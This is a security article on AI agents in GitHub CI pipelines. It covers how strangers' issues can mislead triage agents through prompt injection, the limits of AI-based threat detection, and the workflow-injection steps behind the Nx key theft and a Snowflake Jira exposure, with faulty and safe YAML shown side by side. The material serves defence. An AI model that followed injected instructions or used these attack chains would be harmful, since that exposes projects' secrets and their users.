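The next check covers the agent's tools and credentials, which limit what a misled agent can do. Snyk notes that an agent that sorts issues does not need to run shell commands or edit files. Removing shell access does not make the credentials safe. Microsoft found that Claude Code's GitHub action shielded its credentials from the agent's shell but not from its file-reading tool. Anthropic fixed this in Claude Code 2.1.128 on 5 May 2026. Microsoft also recommends giving each workflow a separate key with the fewest possible rights, and setting an alert for when someone uses the key from a new address.

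A guideline called the "Agents Rule of Two", which Microsoft recommends, combines these checks. An AI workflow should never have all three of the following:

- input from people the project does not trust
- access to secrets or sensitive systems
- the ability to change things or communicate with the outside

Cline's workflow had all three. It read strangers' issues, held an API key and could both run commands and reach the web.

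Finally, the reviewer should ask whether a separate job with fewer rights could do the writing. The agent's job then needs only read access. It passes its suggestion to the second job, which runs no model and checks the suggestion before acting on it. Both versions below belong to the second job and handle the shell correctly.

```yaml
# Faulty: the model chooses the issue, and the step accepts any label
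- env:
    GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
    GH_REPO: ${{ github.repository }}
    ISSUE: ${{ needs.suggest.outputs.issue }}
    LABEL: ${{ needs.suggest.outputs.label }}
  run: gh issue edit "$ISSUE" --add-label "$LABEL"
```

# Safe: GitHub supplies the issue number, and the script accepts three labels
- env:
    GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
    GH_REPO: ${{ github.repository }}
    ISSUE: ${{ github.event.issue.number }}
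    LABEL: ${{ needs.suggest.outputs.label }}
  run: |
    case "$LABEL" in
      bug|question|documentation)
        gh issue edit "$ISSUE" --add-label "$LABEL" ;;
      *)
        echo "Label not allowed"; exit 1 ;;
    esac
```

In the safe version, a stranger who misleads the model can do no more than put the wrong label on the issue that started the workflow. Google's example script checked the labels but accepted any issue number from the model, so one person's issue could change the labels on somebody else's. Google has since corrected the script.

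The label is also a risk if it starts another workflow. Some projects use a label as a maintainer's approval to run tests with secrets, so the list of accepted labels must not include that label.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub offers a product that builds this separation into the workflow. It is called GitHub Agentic Workflows, and authors write most of the workflow in plain English. GitHub (2026) released it as a technical preview on 13 February 2026, and it became generally available on 28 October, according to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*. A small workflow for sorting issues could look like this:

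```markdown
---
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
safe-outputs:
  add-labels:
    allowed: [bug, question, documentation]
---
# Issue triage

Read issue #${{ github.event.issue.number }} and add the label that fits best.
```

The author saves this as a Markdown file, for example `triage.md`, and runs the command `gh aw compile`. The command produces an ordinary workflow, `triage.lock.yml`, which GitHub Actions then runs. (Despite its name, this file has nothing to do with `actions.lock`, the list of pinned actions.)

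A reviewer needs to read both files. GitHub's *Editing Workflows* explains that the compiler copies only the settings between the `---` lines into the YAML file. Each run therefore uses the triggers, permissions, tools and network rules in `triage.lock.yml`, even if somebody has changed them in the Markdown file without compiling it. The English instructions stay in `triage.md`, and the workflow loads them each time it runs. An edit to them takes effect on the next run without changing the YAML, so a project that requires approval only for changes to YAML files would miss it.

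The easiest way to check that the settings match is to compile the Markdown file again and see whether the YAML file changes. The compiled file begins with a list of the secrets and outside actions it uses, as GitHub's *Workflow Structure* shows. The list saves time, but it consists of comments, so a hand-edited file can use a secret that the list omits.

GitHub designed the product on the assumption that the agent will misbehave, and *Under the hood* (2026) describes the main safeguards. The agent runs in a container with restricted internet access and has read-only access to GitHub. The key for the model stays in a separate container that forwards the agent's requests, so the agent never sees the key. To post a comment or open a pull request, the agent must put a request in a queue. After the agent finishes, other software checks that the workflow's author allowed this kind of change, limits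 the number of changes, and removes secrets and unwanted content.

GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes a further job that looks for injection attempts, leaked secrets and malicious code before GitHub applies any changes. Because this job also uses AI, an outsider may be able to mislead it too. The limits on the kind and number of changes are more dependable because they don't rely on a model's judgement.

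The product's integrity filtering also lets a project hide issues and comments from the agent based on their authors' relationship to the repository. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* argues that this works better over time than searching for suspicious phrases, which attackers learn to reword. But a workflow that sorts strangers' issues has to read them, and GitHub allows the English instructions to include an issue's title. The safety of such a workflow depends mostly on the limits on what the agent can do.

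A workflow's author can weaken those limits. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that the protections do not cover write permissions granted directly or custom jobs the author adds. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, setting `forks: ["*"]` lifts the default block on pull requests from forks. In an agent's pull request, a reviewer should therefore look between the `---` lines for any `write` permission, `jobs:` section or `forks:` entry, and ask the author why the workflow needs it.

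## How often AI-written pipelines contain these faults

No published study has run the same security scanner over workflows written by agents and workflows written by people, which would be the most direct way to compare how often they contain these faults. Researchers have counted how often agents edit pipelines, scanned agents' changes to risky files, and compared agents with people on related tasks such as choosing package versions. Agents' changes often contain milder faults, above all unpinned references, but so do people's workflows. There are almost no data on how often agents introduce workflow injection or misused triggers, which attackers exploited repeatedly in 2026.

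### Telling an agent's work from a person's

Most of the evidence comes from one dataset, AIDev, which collects pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. The studies below cover five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Since GitHub doesn't reliably record whether a person or an agent wrote a change, AIDev's creators inferred it from commit messages, pull request descriptions and users' own statements. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) reports that a manual check found the inference right 94% of the time. Ghaleb expects the errors to make differences between groups look smaller than they are.

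This method finds only agents that leave a trace. If a developer has an agent write a workflow on their laptop and commits it under their own name, the change looks like a person's. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, found that the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code in 41% of cases. Any "human" comparison group from 2025 or later may therefore include a good deal of agents' work. The method also counts some human work as agents', because people often add commits to pull requests that agents opened.

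AIDev also has gaps. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) examined a later edition and found that GitHub had not supplied file lists for many large pull requests. The dataset lacked usable file data for 94.5% of Claude Code's merged pull requests from June and July 2025, so AIDev's figures for Claude Code need particular caution.

Ghaleb also used an edition of the dataset from 28 October 2025, so those results describe agents at least a year older than those of late 2026.

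### How often agents edit pipelines

Ghaleb's data contain 711,923 file changes, of which 23,161 (3.25%) were to YAML files. Projects use YAML for many purposes, and only 7,817 of the changes, about 1.1% of the total, were to pipeline files. The paper's abstract gives the pipeline share as 3.25%, about three times the correct figure.

Pipeline changes make up a larger share of agents' work when counted by pull request instead of by file. Agents changed a pipeline in 2,383 of 33,580 pull requests, or about one in 14. GitHub Actions accounted for 7,565 of the pipeline changes (96.77%), followed by Azure Pipelines with 105 and CircleCI with 78. Copilot made all but one of the Azure changes, and Microsoft owns both products.

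Ghaleb then compared agents' pull requests that changed a pipeline with agents' other pull requests, measuring how often maintainers merged them and how often their 99,930 workflow runs succeeded.

| Agent | Merged, with pipeline changes | Merged, without | Runs succeeded, with pipeline changes | Runs succeeded, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 77.0% | 82.9% | 64.0% | 64.1% |
| Devin | 63.4% | 52.5% | 83.2% | 81.3% |
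| Claude Code | 61.0% | 58.9% | 78.4% | 72.4% |
| Cursor | 60.0% | 65.7% | 83.1% | 79.1% |
| Copilot | 58.7% | 40.9% | 74.8% | 68.8% |
| All five | 67.77% | 71.80% | 75.59% | 74.87% |

Overall, maintainers merged pipeline changes slightly less often, and the runs succeeded about equally often. The merge gap may partly reflect which agents edit pipelines. Codex had the highest merge rate for both kinds of change but edited YAML least. Copilot stands out because its pipeline changes did much better than its other work, by 17.75 percentage points. (The abstract gives 15.63.)

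Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their other code. That is fair if "reliable" means that the pipeline runs. The study did not compare agents with people, and neither of its measures has much to do with security.

### Why merges and successful runs don't show security

Maintainers merge a change because it does what the project wants, and it can do that while calling an action by tag or lacking a `permissions` block. A workflow with an injection fault still passes its tests. A token with too many rights makes a run more likely to succeed, because no step fails for lack of permission. An agent that repairs a broken release by adding `write-all` would therefore improve its score on both of Ghaleb's measures.

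Pull request runs also miss some of the most sensitive workflows. A release workflow typically runs for the first time at the next release. An agent's edit to a `pull_request_target` or `issue_comment` workflow doesn't run until someone merges it.

Merging is weaker evidence when no person has read the change first. Soualhi and Suleiman studied merged pull requests from June and July 2025 that changed both application code and infrastructure, a category that includes pipelines, containers, server definitions and automation scripts. These made up about 4.5% of agents' pull requests. Depending on the dataset, between 43.1% and 56.2% of them were merged without review by anyone else, in a median time of under 31 minutes. Someone, such as the developer who gave the agent the task, may still have read the change before opening the pull request.

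Reviewers looked at far more of the same kind of pull requests when people wrote them, 72.2% to 73.4%, whether or not the change touched infrastructure. Among outside contributors without write access, Soualhi and Suleiman found that the odds of a human review were 63.7% lower if the author was an agent. When reviewers looked at an agent's infrastructure changes, merging took much longer, and changes to pipeline files took 3.8 times as long.

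In one dataset, the share of agents' pull requests that received a review rose from 47.5% to 53.1% when infrastructure was involved, but in the other it fell from 52.5% to 36.2%. Many agent-written pipeline changes evidently reach the main branch unreviewed, and maintainers don't seem to treat them consistently.

### What a scan of agents' changes found

*Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) is the only large security scan of agents' changes to pipelines and similar files. It covers 16,112 file changes in 4,022 pull requests from AIDev, limited to the files where a mistake could do the most damage, which are pipeline files, infrastructure definitions, shell scripts and files likely to contain secrets. The scan detected at least one security smell in 1,563 of the pull requests (38.9%), and 8,701 smells in total.

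| Category | Examples | Smells | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain integrity | Actions and images called by a movable tag, unpinned installs | 7,160 | 82.3% |
| Excessive privilege | Containers that run as root, `sudo`, broad pipeline permissions | 835 | 9.6% |
| Secrets and identity | Passwords, keys and tokens written into a file | 294 | 3.4% |
| Weak configuration | Debug modes, secrets in logs, encryption switched off | 163 | 1.9% |
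| Open networks | Services open to any address | 153 | 1.8% |
| Unencrypted transport | Plain HTTP addresses, weak ciphers | 96 | 1.1% |

Pinning would fix more than four in five of the smells. An unpinned reference can cause serious harm, as the tj-actions and Trivy attacks showed, but only if someone tampers with the component it names. Secrets made up 99.6% of the critical findings, so at most about 295 of the 8,701 smells were critical.

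Two language models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, scanned the lines that each change added and labelled the smells, and the team combined their reports. This method needs checking because language models often disagree about workflows. In *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* (2026), four models judged workflows against a checklist, and in 35% of cases fewer than three of them agreed.

Sakib and colleagues tested their judges on 376 file changes that people had also labelled. People agreed with 90.8% of the judges' flags (precision), and the judges found 77.5% of the real smells (recall).

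If the judges flagged 100 changes, the human labellers would agree with about 91 of the flags. Those 91 are only 77.5% of the changes that deserved a flag, so about 117 deserved one and the judges missed about 26. The true count would therefore be about 17% higher than the number of flags. This correction doesn't apply to the 38.9% figure, because the average pull request contained four of these changes and one flag was enough to count the pull request. Agreement between the judges and the labellers also doesn't show that anyone could exploit the smell.

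The scan has other limits that matter more than the judges' errors:

- The 38.9% applies only to pull requests that touch high-risk files. Agents' pull requests in general would have a lower rate.
- It has no human comparison. Nobody ran the same judges on people's changes to the same kinds of file.
- The categories don't include workflow injection, misused triggers, unsafe caches or conditions that are always true.
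- The judges saw only added lines, so they could not notice that an agent had deleted a `permissions` block.

The rates for individual agents were fairly close, from 34.9% for Codex to 45.5% for Copilot. Rates varied more by project language, with 55.3% for JavaScript and 31.8% for Python. The rate was 53.6% among pull requests of 1,000 lines or more, which is expected because more lines give more chances for a smell.

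A poster presenting the study also lists a flag rate of 87.6% for pipeline and Docker files. This would be the most relevant figure, but it is hard to interpret. If 87.6% of the 2,383 pull requests in Ghaleb's count had a smell, that would be about 2,090, which is more than Sakib and colleagues flagged in their whole sample. The figure may instead be the share of flagged items that came from these files, so it would be unwise to quote it as the fault rate of agents' pipelines.

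### Who leaked the secrets

The team checked the 294 secrets by hand and confirmed that 272 were credentials written into a file, but only 74 were genuine. The rest were presumably harmless placeholders or test values.

People had added 67.6% (about 50) of the genuine secrets found in pull requests that agents opened, so blaming the agent for every one would be wrong about two times in three. Agents had added the other 24, or at most one for every 170 pull requests. This doesn't show that agents are more careful than people, because Sakib and colleagues don't say how much of the code in these pull requests each wrote.

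*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports a difference in the same direction for ordinary code, where 0.9% of agents' pull requests contained a hard-coded credential, compared with 2.2% of people's.

Only 14 of the 74 real secrets drew a warning, and the listed sources of those warnings were all automated tools, such as Qodo, GitHub Advanced Security and Copilot. Sakib and colleagues conclude that review missed the other 60, or 81.1%, before the code went in. However, the poster's chart labels those 60 "silently removed", which suggests that somebody noticed at least some of them and removed them without comment. The owner still has to replace a removed secret, because Git keeps the old version in the project's history.

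### Experiments in which models write pipelines

Researchers can also give a model a description and examine the file it writes, instead of collecting agents' work. They then know which model wrote the file and can give every model the same task. Zhang and colleagues did this for GitHub workflows in 2024. *Can LLMs Write CI?* (Ghaleb and Rathnayake, 2025) and *Doc2CI* (Ghaleb, 2026) used descriptions from the official documentation of CI services. *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (2026) covers infrastructure as code, meaning files that define servers and networks.

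| Experiment | What the models wrote | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GitHub workflows | Injection faults, valid syntax and similarity to the original | Faulty workflows from all three models |
| Ghaleb and Rathnayake | GitHub Actions configuration from 1,318 descriptions | Similarity to the documentation's example | At most 69% similar, 3% identical |
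| *Doc2CI* | 53,808 configurations for four CI services | Similarity and valid structure | 70.8% had a valid structure |
| *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* | Infrastructure files | Security smells | 7% fully secure |

Only Zhang and colleagues tested pipelines for security, and they checked only for injection. They ran Argus, a scanner that tracks untrusted text through a workflow, on every output with valid syntax. It found injection faults in 97 workflows from GPT-3.5, 274 from CodeLlama and 345 from StarChat. The paper doesn't give the number of workflows scanned, so these counts can't be turned into rates.

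Each prompt described an existing workflow in which Argus's creators had found no vulnerability, so a person had already done the same job without a known injection fault. Because the researchers had removed people's faulty workflows, using these results to compare models with people would be unfair to the models. The results do show that a model can introduce an injection fault when nothing in the task requires one.

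Most of the faulty workflows came from models that Zhang and colleagues had trained further on workflow tasks. CodeLlama wrote 26 when given only the description, 35 when also shown an example, and 213 after the extra training. GPT-3.5 without extra training wrote 21 from the description alone and 10 with an example. The finished workflows in the training material had no known faults, but the material also included faulty workflows for an exercise in detecting injections, and the models may have picked up the pattern from those. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with a current agent, which can read the whole repository and run a scanner on its own work.

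The two experiments based on documentation tested whether the configuration was right. In *Doc2CI*, 16 models wrote files for GitHub Actions, CircleCI, GitLab CI and Travis CI. Of these files, 97.1% were readable YAML, but only 70.8% had the structure the service requires. In a manual check of 385 files, 41.3% were usable, 31.7% were partly right and 27.0% were unusable. The most common errors were misread instructions and missing parts.

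On GitHub Actions, GPT-4o came closest to the documentation's examples, but only 17.2% of its files had a valid structure. That figure should be read with care because the prompt asked for a minimal configuration, and in 80% of cases GPT-4o returned only the few relevant lines. Ghaleb's prompt also told the models not to add directives the task didn't need. This would often rule out a `permissions` block, so a later security scan of these 53,808 files would partly measure the effect of the prompt.

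The infrastructure experiment did test security. ChatGPT wrote insecure files without any warning in 75% of cases, and Gemini in 56%. Both produced fully secure files only 7% of the time. When the researchers added the word "secure" to the request, the share of insecure files without a warning fell to 44% for ChatGPT and 34% for Gemini. Still, at most 19% of the outputs were fully secure, so a maintainer can't rely on the request alone. These files describe servers rather than pipelines, so the percentages don't transfer to workflows.

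### The same faults in people's workflows

People's workflows contain the same smells, often at higher rates, so the 38.9% rate is less alarming than it sounds. Studies from before coding agents give the cleanest human baseline. *Beyond the YAML File* (2026) cites earlier work in which fewer than 3% of repositories followed the advice to call actions by commit hash. If nearly everyone calls actions by tag, a scanner that flags each tag will flag almost any new workflow, whoever wrote it.

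Abrokwah and Ghaleb (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows*, checked about 380 workflows from projects in three programming languages. They found that 71.2% set no permissions and another 5.8% called an action by branch. They treat all workflows that set no permissions as having a token that can write to everything, which overlooks GitHub's change of default in 2023.

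| Fault | Workflows in general | Agents' changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unpinned actions | Fewer than 3% of repositories use hashes | 7,160 smells, including unpinned packages and images, in 4,022 pull requests |
| Missing or excessive permissions | 71.2% of workflows set none; 46.3% of jobs in popular projects hold more than they need | 835 smells, which also cover containers and scripts |
| Hard-coded credentials | 2.2% of people's pull requests, all kinds of code | 0.9% of agents' pull requests, all kinds of code |
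| Privileged fork triggers | None in about 380 workflows | Not measured |
| Workflow injection | 38% of organisations have at least one workflow with this fault or a dangerous trigger | Only Zhang and colleagues' laboratory counts |

The table's two columns count different things, so its rows don't support a precise comparison. The 46.3% figure comes from Moazen and colleagues, and the 38% comes from Datadog. Neither separated workflows by author, and agents may have written some of the files. The table does show that people already handle pinning and permissions so poorly that agents have little room to do worse.

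Estimates of how often the dangerous faults occur vary widely. *Beyond the YAML File* also cites an earlier finding that 23.7% of workflows let a pull request run arbitrary code. That figure seems to include ordinary test workflows, which run a contributor's code by design and without secrets. Abrokwah and Ghaleb found no privileged fork triggers, but their sample was too small to find many. Novee confirmed exploitable faults in about 1% of widely used repositories, and a typical repository has three workflow files. If one file in each affected repository is exploitable, that is about 0.3% of files, and a sample of 380 files would be expected to contain about one.

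Such faults are rare, so it is hard to compare agents with people. A study would need thousands of workflows from each group to detect even a doubling of the rate.

### Where researchers did compare agents with people

The closest comparison concerns package versions, which affect pipelines because a build job installs whatever the project lists. In *Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates*, Singla, Amusuo and colleagues (2026) examined 117,062 changes to the files in which projects list their packages, drawn from 33,596 pull requests by agents and 6,618 by people, again in AIDev. For each package added or version changed, they checked whether a public advisory described a vulnerability in the new version. They ignored advisories published after the pull request, so they counted only problems that its author could have known about.

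| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Versions chosen | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known to be vulnerable at the time | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Vulnerable choices that need a new major version to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Vulnerable packages removed or updated | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net change in vulnerable packages | 98 more | 1,316 fewer |

Agents chose a vulnerable version in roughly 25 of every thousand choices, compared with 16 for people. The agents' mistakes were also harder to undo because fixing them more often required a new major version. A major version often changes how a package works, so the project may have to adapt its own code. A fixed version existed for 86.58% of the agents' vulnerable choices, so a simple check at the time of the pull request could have prevented most of them.

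The largest difference is in the last row, and it depends heavily on the task. Someone clearing a list of security warnings will remove many vulnerable packages, while an agent told to build a new feature will mostly add packages. Singla and colleagues recognise this problem and use the human figures only as context, with no statistical test of the difference in rates. They also report that people's largest pull requests were much larger than the agents', which suggests that the tasks differed. The agents did better on severity, since 12.0% of their vulnerabilities were critical, compared with 23.3% of people's.

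These findings don't cover workflow files, but agents may well pick outdated actions in the same way.

Studies of ordinary code disagree about whether agents write less secure code than people. *Not All Agents Are Equal* looked for particular faults in pull requests and found that those from agents had fewer hard-coded credentials and fewer cases of code that executes text as a program (0.2% against 0.8%). *SWE-chat* counted everything the scanner Semgrep reported in commits from users' own sessions, and found that commits written almost entirely by agents introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of commits by people alone. Neither result can replace a test on pipelines.

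*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) uses a better design, matching agents' pull requests with similar ones by people before comparing them. It measures "sustainability smells", such as renting more server capacity than a project needs, but not security. Running a security scanner on workflows matched in the same way would show how agents compare with people on security.

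### Do agents multiply insecure patterns?

Novee, the company behind the Cordyceps scan, has made the strongest claim about agents. According to SecurityWeek, Novee says agentic coding has reproduced insecure patterns across millions of repositories through automatically generated workflows. This claim combines several statements that need separate evidence.

Agents reproduce common insecure patterns. Sakib and colleagues found thousands of unpinned references in agents' changes, and both models in the infrastructure experiment produced insecure files. Faults also spread when workflows are copied, as happened with GitHub's old template for summarising issues, but nobody recorded whether people or agents had copied it.

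No published count supports the claim that AI agents have edited millions of pipelines, or anywhere near that many. Ghaleb found 2,383 pull requests in which agents changed a pipeline, in a dataset limited to popular projects. Agents have surely edited many more pipelines since then, including in private repositories. Novee's own scan didn't separate agents' workflows from people's. In data up to August 2025, Rostami Mazrae and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that AI tools had changed how often people create or maintain workflows.

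Most of these insecure patterns were common long before agents could write workflows. Agents make them more common only if they produce more faults than people would have in their place. No study has tested this for workflows. The dependency study gives some reason to suspect that they do, but the findings on credentials give some reason to doubt it.

Agents that make no more faults per workflow than people could still increase the total number of faults by writing more workflows. For example, an agent might help a small project set up automatic releases that its maintainer would never have built by hand. The project would then have a pipeline with a publishing key in it, where before it had no pipeline. Comparing fault rates per file would miss this effect, and Novee's claim may turn out to be right for that reason.

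Researchers could test whether agents introduce these faults more often than people do by running a workflow scanner on the files from Ghaleb's dataset, which contains 7,565 agent changes to GitHub Actions files, and on matched files by people. If one file in 300 has an exploitable fault, as the rough estimate from Novee's scan suggests, and each change concerned a different file, the agents' group would contain about 25 faulty files. A rate twice as high would give about 50, a large enough difference to detect. However, many of the changes touch the same file, so a reliable answer would probably need a larger and more recent collection.

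## Incidents in which an AI tool wrote or reviewed the pipeline

Little research has measured how often agents introduce the faults that attackers exploit, so much of the argument relies on individual incidents. Two are often cited as cases in which an AI tool introduced the fault. In August 2025 attackers stole the publishing key of Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, through a workflow that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reportedly helped write. In August 2026 a security company blamed GitHub Copilot for a faulty workflow at the data company Snowflake, then withdrew the central claim the same evening.

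### The Nx workflow, check by check

On 21 August 2025 the Nx project added a small workflow to check that pull request titles followed its naming rules. Five days later, malicious versions of Nx appeared on npm in an attack that security companies call s1ngularity (CVE-2025-10894). Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c nx* reproduces the faulty lines from the project's advisory. They appear below, shortened, beside a safe version.

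```yaml
# This workflow is faulty. An outsider can put shell commands in a pull request
# title, and they will run with access to the project's own token.
on:
  pull_request_target:
    types: [opened, edited, synchronize, reopened]
jobs:
  validate:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - name: Validate PR title
        run: |
          echo "Validating PR title: ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}"
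```

# Safe: the title stays data, and the token can only read
on:
  pull_request:
    types: [opened, edited, synchronize, reopened]
permissions:
  contents: read
jobs:
  validate:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - name: Validate PR title
        env:
          PR_TITLE: ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}
        run: |
          echo "Validating PR title: $PR_TITLE"
```

The faulty line only wrote a message to the log, so the workflow would have worked without it. In *S1ngularity*, Juri Strumpflohner (2025) of the Nx team lists three conditions that made the attack possible, counting the trigger and the pasted title as one. The table separates these two and shows where a reviewer could have found each condition.

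| Check | What Nx had | Where a reviewer could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it? | `pull_request_target`, open to any GitHub account | In the new file |
| Does outside text reach a script? | The title, pasted into a `run` step | In the new file |
| What can the token do? | Read and write, the repository's default | In the repository's settings |
| What else can the token reach? | A publishing workflow that a program could start, with the npm key inside | In an older workflow file |

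Either of the first two rows was reason enough to send the file back. The third was there because the repository was created before GitHub made read-only the default in February 2023 and had kept the broad setting.

The fourth row shows why the team underestimated the problem. In the advisory, the Nx developers write that they understood the injection once somebody reported it, but not how it could expose a secret, because the title check had no secrets of its own. The file indeed had none, but the token it ran with could start another workflow that had one.

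### How a title check led to the publishing key

The publishing workflow, `publish.yml`, had the `workflow_dispatch` trigger, which lets someone with write access start a workflow by hand. The team used it to publish test versions from pull requests. A program with a suitable token can also use this trigger through GitHub's API, and the attackers had such a token as soon as their title ran as code.

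Branch protection rules kept the token from changing `master`, the project's main branch, but not from creating a new branch. According to Strumpflohner, the attackers created a branch, replaced a script that the publishing workflow runs with one that sent them the npm key, and started the workflow on that branch. They then deleted their branches and the records of the runs, which made the theft harder to notice in the two days before they used the key.

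*Nx Investigation Reveals GitHub Actions Workflow Exploit Led to npm Token Theft* (Gooding, 2025) gives dates for the main steps. The times below are in US Eastern time and mostly come from the advisory.

| Date in August 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 | Nx adds the workflow |
| 22 | The team removes it from `master` after the security researcher Adnan Khan points out the fault on X |
| 24 | Attackers steal the npm key |
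| 26, 6:32 PM | The first malicious versions appear on npm |
| 26, 10:44 PM | The malicious versions of `nx` and most of the affected plugins are gone |
| 27, 6:20 AM | The last two plugins are gone |
| 27, 3:14 PM | The team rebases its outdated branches, which removes the old workflow from them |

Strumpflohner gives the exposure as four hours. That fits the main package, but two plugins, `@nx/key` and `@nx/enterprise-cloud`, stayed up for almost twelve.

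Khan had publicly described how to use the fault to steal an npm key. Gooding notes that such posts pressure projects to act, and Nx did act within a day. But Gooding adds that this post also gave attackers a head start while other copies of the workflow remained.

Gooding puts Nx's weekly downloads at 4.6 million, and Strumpflohner puts them at about 6 million. When installed, the malicious versions ran a script that searched the computer for passwords, keys and tokens and uploaded what it found to a public repository under the victim's GitHub account. *Analysis of the NPM s1ngularity attack*, a personal blog post, reports over 2,000 affected GitHub accounts. Some victims got a malicious version without choosing to install anything that day, because Nx's extension for the code editor VS Code fetched the newest version of Nx whenever it started.

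The team could tell that the packages had not come through its pipeline because they lacked provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. But npm also installs packages without provenance, so the missing record did not stop users from installing these.

### Why the old branches stayed exposed

The attack came before GitHub's December 2025 change, so a contributor could still choose which branch's copy of the workflow ran. The team had cleaned up `master` within a day, but other branches already had copies of the workflow file. The Nx developers believe the attackers opened their pull request against one of those branches, and the developers reproduced the attack that way on 27 August.

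GitHub Security Lab later reported that two branches, `21.4.x` and `website-21`, still contained the faulty workflow, and called the original fix insufficient (GHSL-2025-111). The lab mentions that publishing to npm already required a second factor, a rule Nx introduced on 27 August. So the lab either checked shortly before that afternoon's rebase or found branches the rebase had missed.

Under GitHub's current rule, removing the file from `master` would have been enough. The rule does not cover `workflow_dispatch`, which still runs on whichever branch the caller specifies, so a publishing workflow with that trigger needs its own protection.

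### Which change would have stopped the theft

Several single changes would have broken the chain, but they differ in whether they would also have protected the forgotten branches.

| Change | Effect on the theft | Covers the old branches? |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the title through an environment variable | No outside command runs | Only if someone corrects every copy |
| Use the `pull_request` trigger | The command runs, with a read-only token and no secrets | Only if someone corrects every copy |
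| Make the repository's default token read-only | The token can neither create a branch nor start the publishing workflow | Yes |
| Keep the npm key in an environment restricted to `master` | The attackers' branch never receives the key | Yes |
| Switch to trusted publishing and do nothing else | No key to steal, but the attackers' branch could still publish | No |

The first change was the best option on 21 August because it removes the fault and takes two lines. The second would have left the injection in place, but an attacker would have gained little from it, because a title check needs no secrets and GitHub (2023) describes the impact of an injection as minimal when the workflow runs only on `pull_request`.

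From 22 August on, the read-only default would have been the better choice. An administrator can set it once, and it applies to every workflow that doesn't set its own permissions, on every branch, including forgotten ones. If made on 22 August, the change would have come two days before the theft. Other workflows that relied on write access would have stopped working until someone listed the permissions they needed. The change is also less complete than removing the injection, because a stranger's command could still have tampered with a shared build cache.

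Within 24 hours of the attack, Nx adopted trusted publishing, which npm had made available only on 31 July. Trusted publishing alone would probably not have protected the project, because the attackers' run came from the right repository and workflow file, which is all that many projects' trust rules check. Nx also began requiring a person to approve each release with a second factor, which closes this gap.

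Nx now requires approval before running pipelines for outside contributors, but this would not have stopped the title check from starting, because in 2025 GitHub exempted `pull_request_target` workflows from that approval. The team also replaced all its GitHub secrets and added CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner, to look for injections before a merge.

Strumpflohner points to a mistake broader than any in the table. Anyone who gained access to the project's repository could publish to npm, so one small fault anywhere was enough to let an attacker publish.

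### Who wrote the Nx workflow

The advisory links the faulty workflow to pull request number 32458. According to *Analysis of the NPM s1ngularity attack*, that pull request carried the note "Generated with Claude Code". Claude Code adds a line like this by default to the pull requests it prepares. The note is the evidence for AI authorship, and it was reported by a blogger who had no part in the investigation.

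In the post-mortem, Strumpflohner does not discuss who wrote the workflow and mentions AI only as something the malware used. On infected computers, the malware tried to get installed AI tools, such as Claude and Gemini, to search for files worth stealing. In the advisory, the developers explain what the faulty lines did but not where they came from. News about Nx as an "AI attack" may therefore refer to the malware's use of AI, which is well documented, or to AI having written the workflow, which is not.

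If the blogger quotes the note correctly, it is good evidence that Claude Code took part in the pull request, and the agent probably wrote the file. The note doesn't show what the developer asked for. The developer may have asked for `pull_request_target` by name so that the check would work on pull requests from forks, or the agent may have chosen it unprompted. A developer may also have edited the file before the merge. The blogger assumes that Claude chose the trigger and that the person responsible didn't know the danger or missed it, which is plausible but a guess.

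Human approval is easier to establish. Strumpflohner writes that every pull request needs explicit approval from at least one of the project's designated code owners. Unless this one was an exception, an owner approved a file with two visible errors. Nx also went through regular security audits.

If an AI tool wrote the file, it was a tool from August 2025. Current agents are much more capable and may or may not still make this mistake.

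### The Snowflake workflow

Snowflake's public repository `snowflakedb/snowflake-connector-net` contains the software that connects .NET programs to Snowflake databases. One of the repository's workflows, `jira_issue.yml`, ran whenever someone opened an issue and used a credential to copy the issue into Jira, the company's internal tracking system.

Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns, has an autonomous tool called Red Agent that looks for such faults. *Wiz Red Agent Finds Its Way Into Snowflake's Internal Jira* (Nagli, 2026) describes how Red Agent scanned Snowflake's repositories under the company's vulnerability reporting programme. The file originally handled titles correctly, but a change that reached the main branch on 18 June 2026 replaced the safe version with the faulty one, shown here in shortened form.

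```yaml
# Faulty: GitHub pastes the title in before sed can clean it
- run: |
    TITLE=$(echo '${{ github.event.issue.title }}' | sed 's/"/\\"/g')

# Safe: jq receives the title as data
- env:
    ISSUE_TITLE: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
  run: |
    jq -n --arg title "$ISSUE_TITLE" '{summary: $title}'
```

The faulty version could reassure a reviewer because it uses `sed` to escape quotation marks. But the escaping comes too late, because the shell reads the title as part of the script before it starts `sed`.

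The job also had an apparent access check, which compared the pull request author's name with the name of a bot. An issue has no pull request, so the author value was empty. Because that differed from the bot's name, the check let everyone through. Even a working version would have blocked only that bot.

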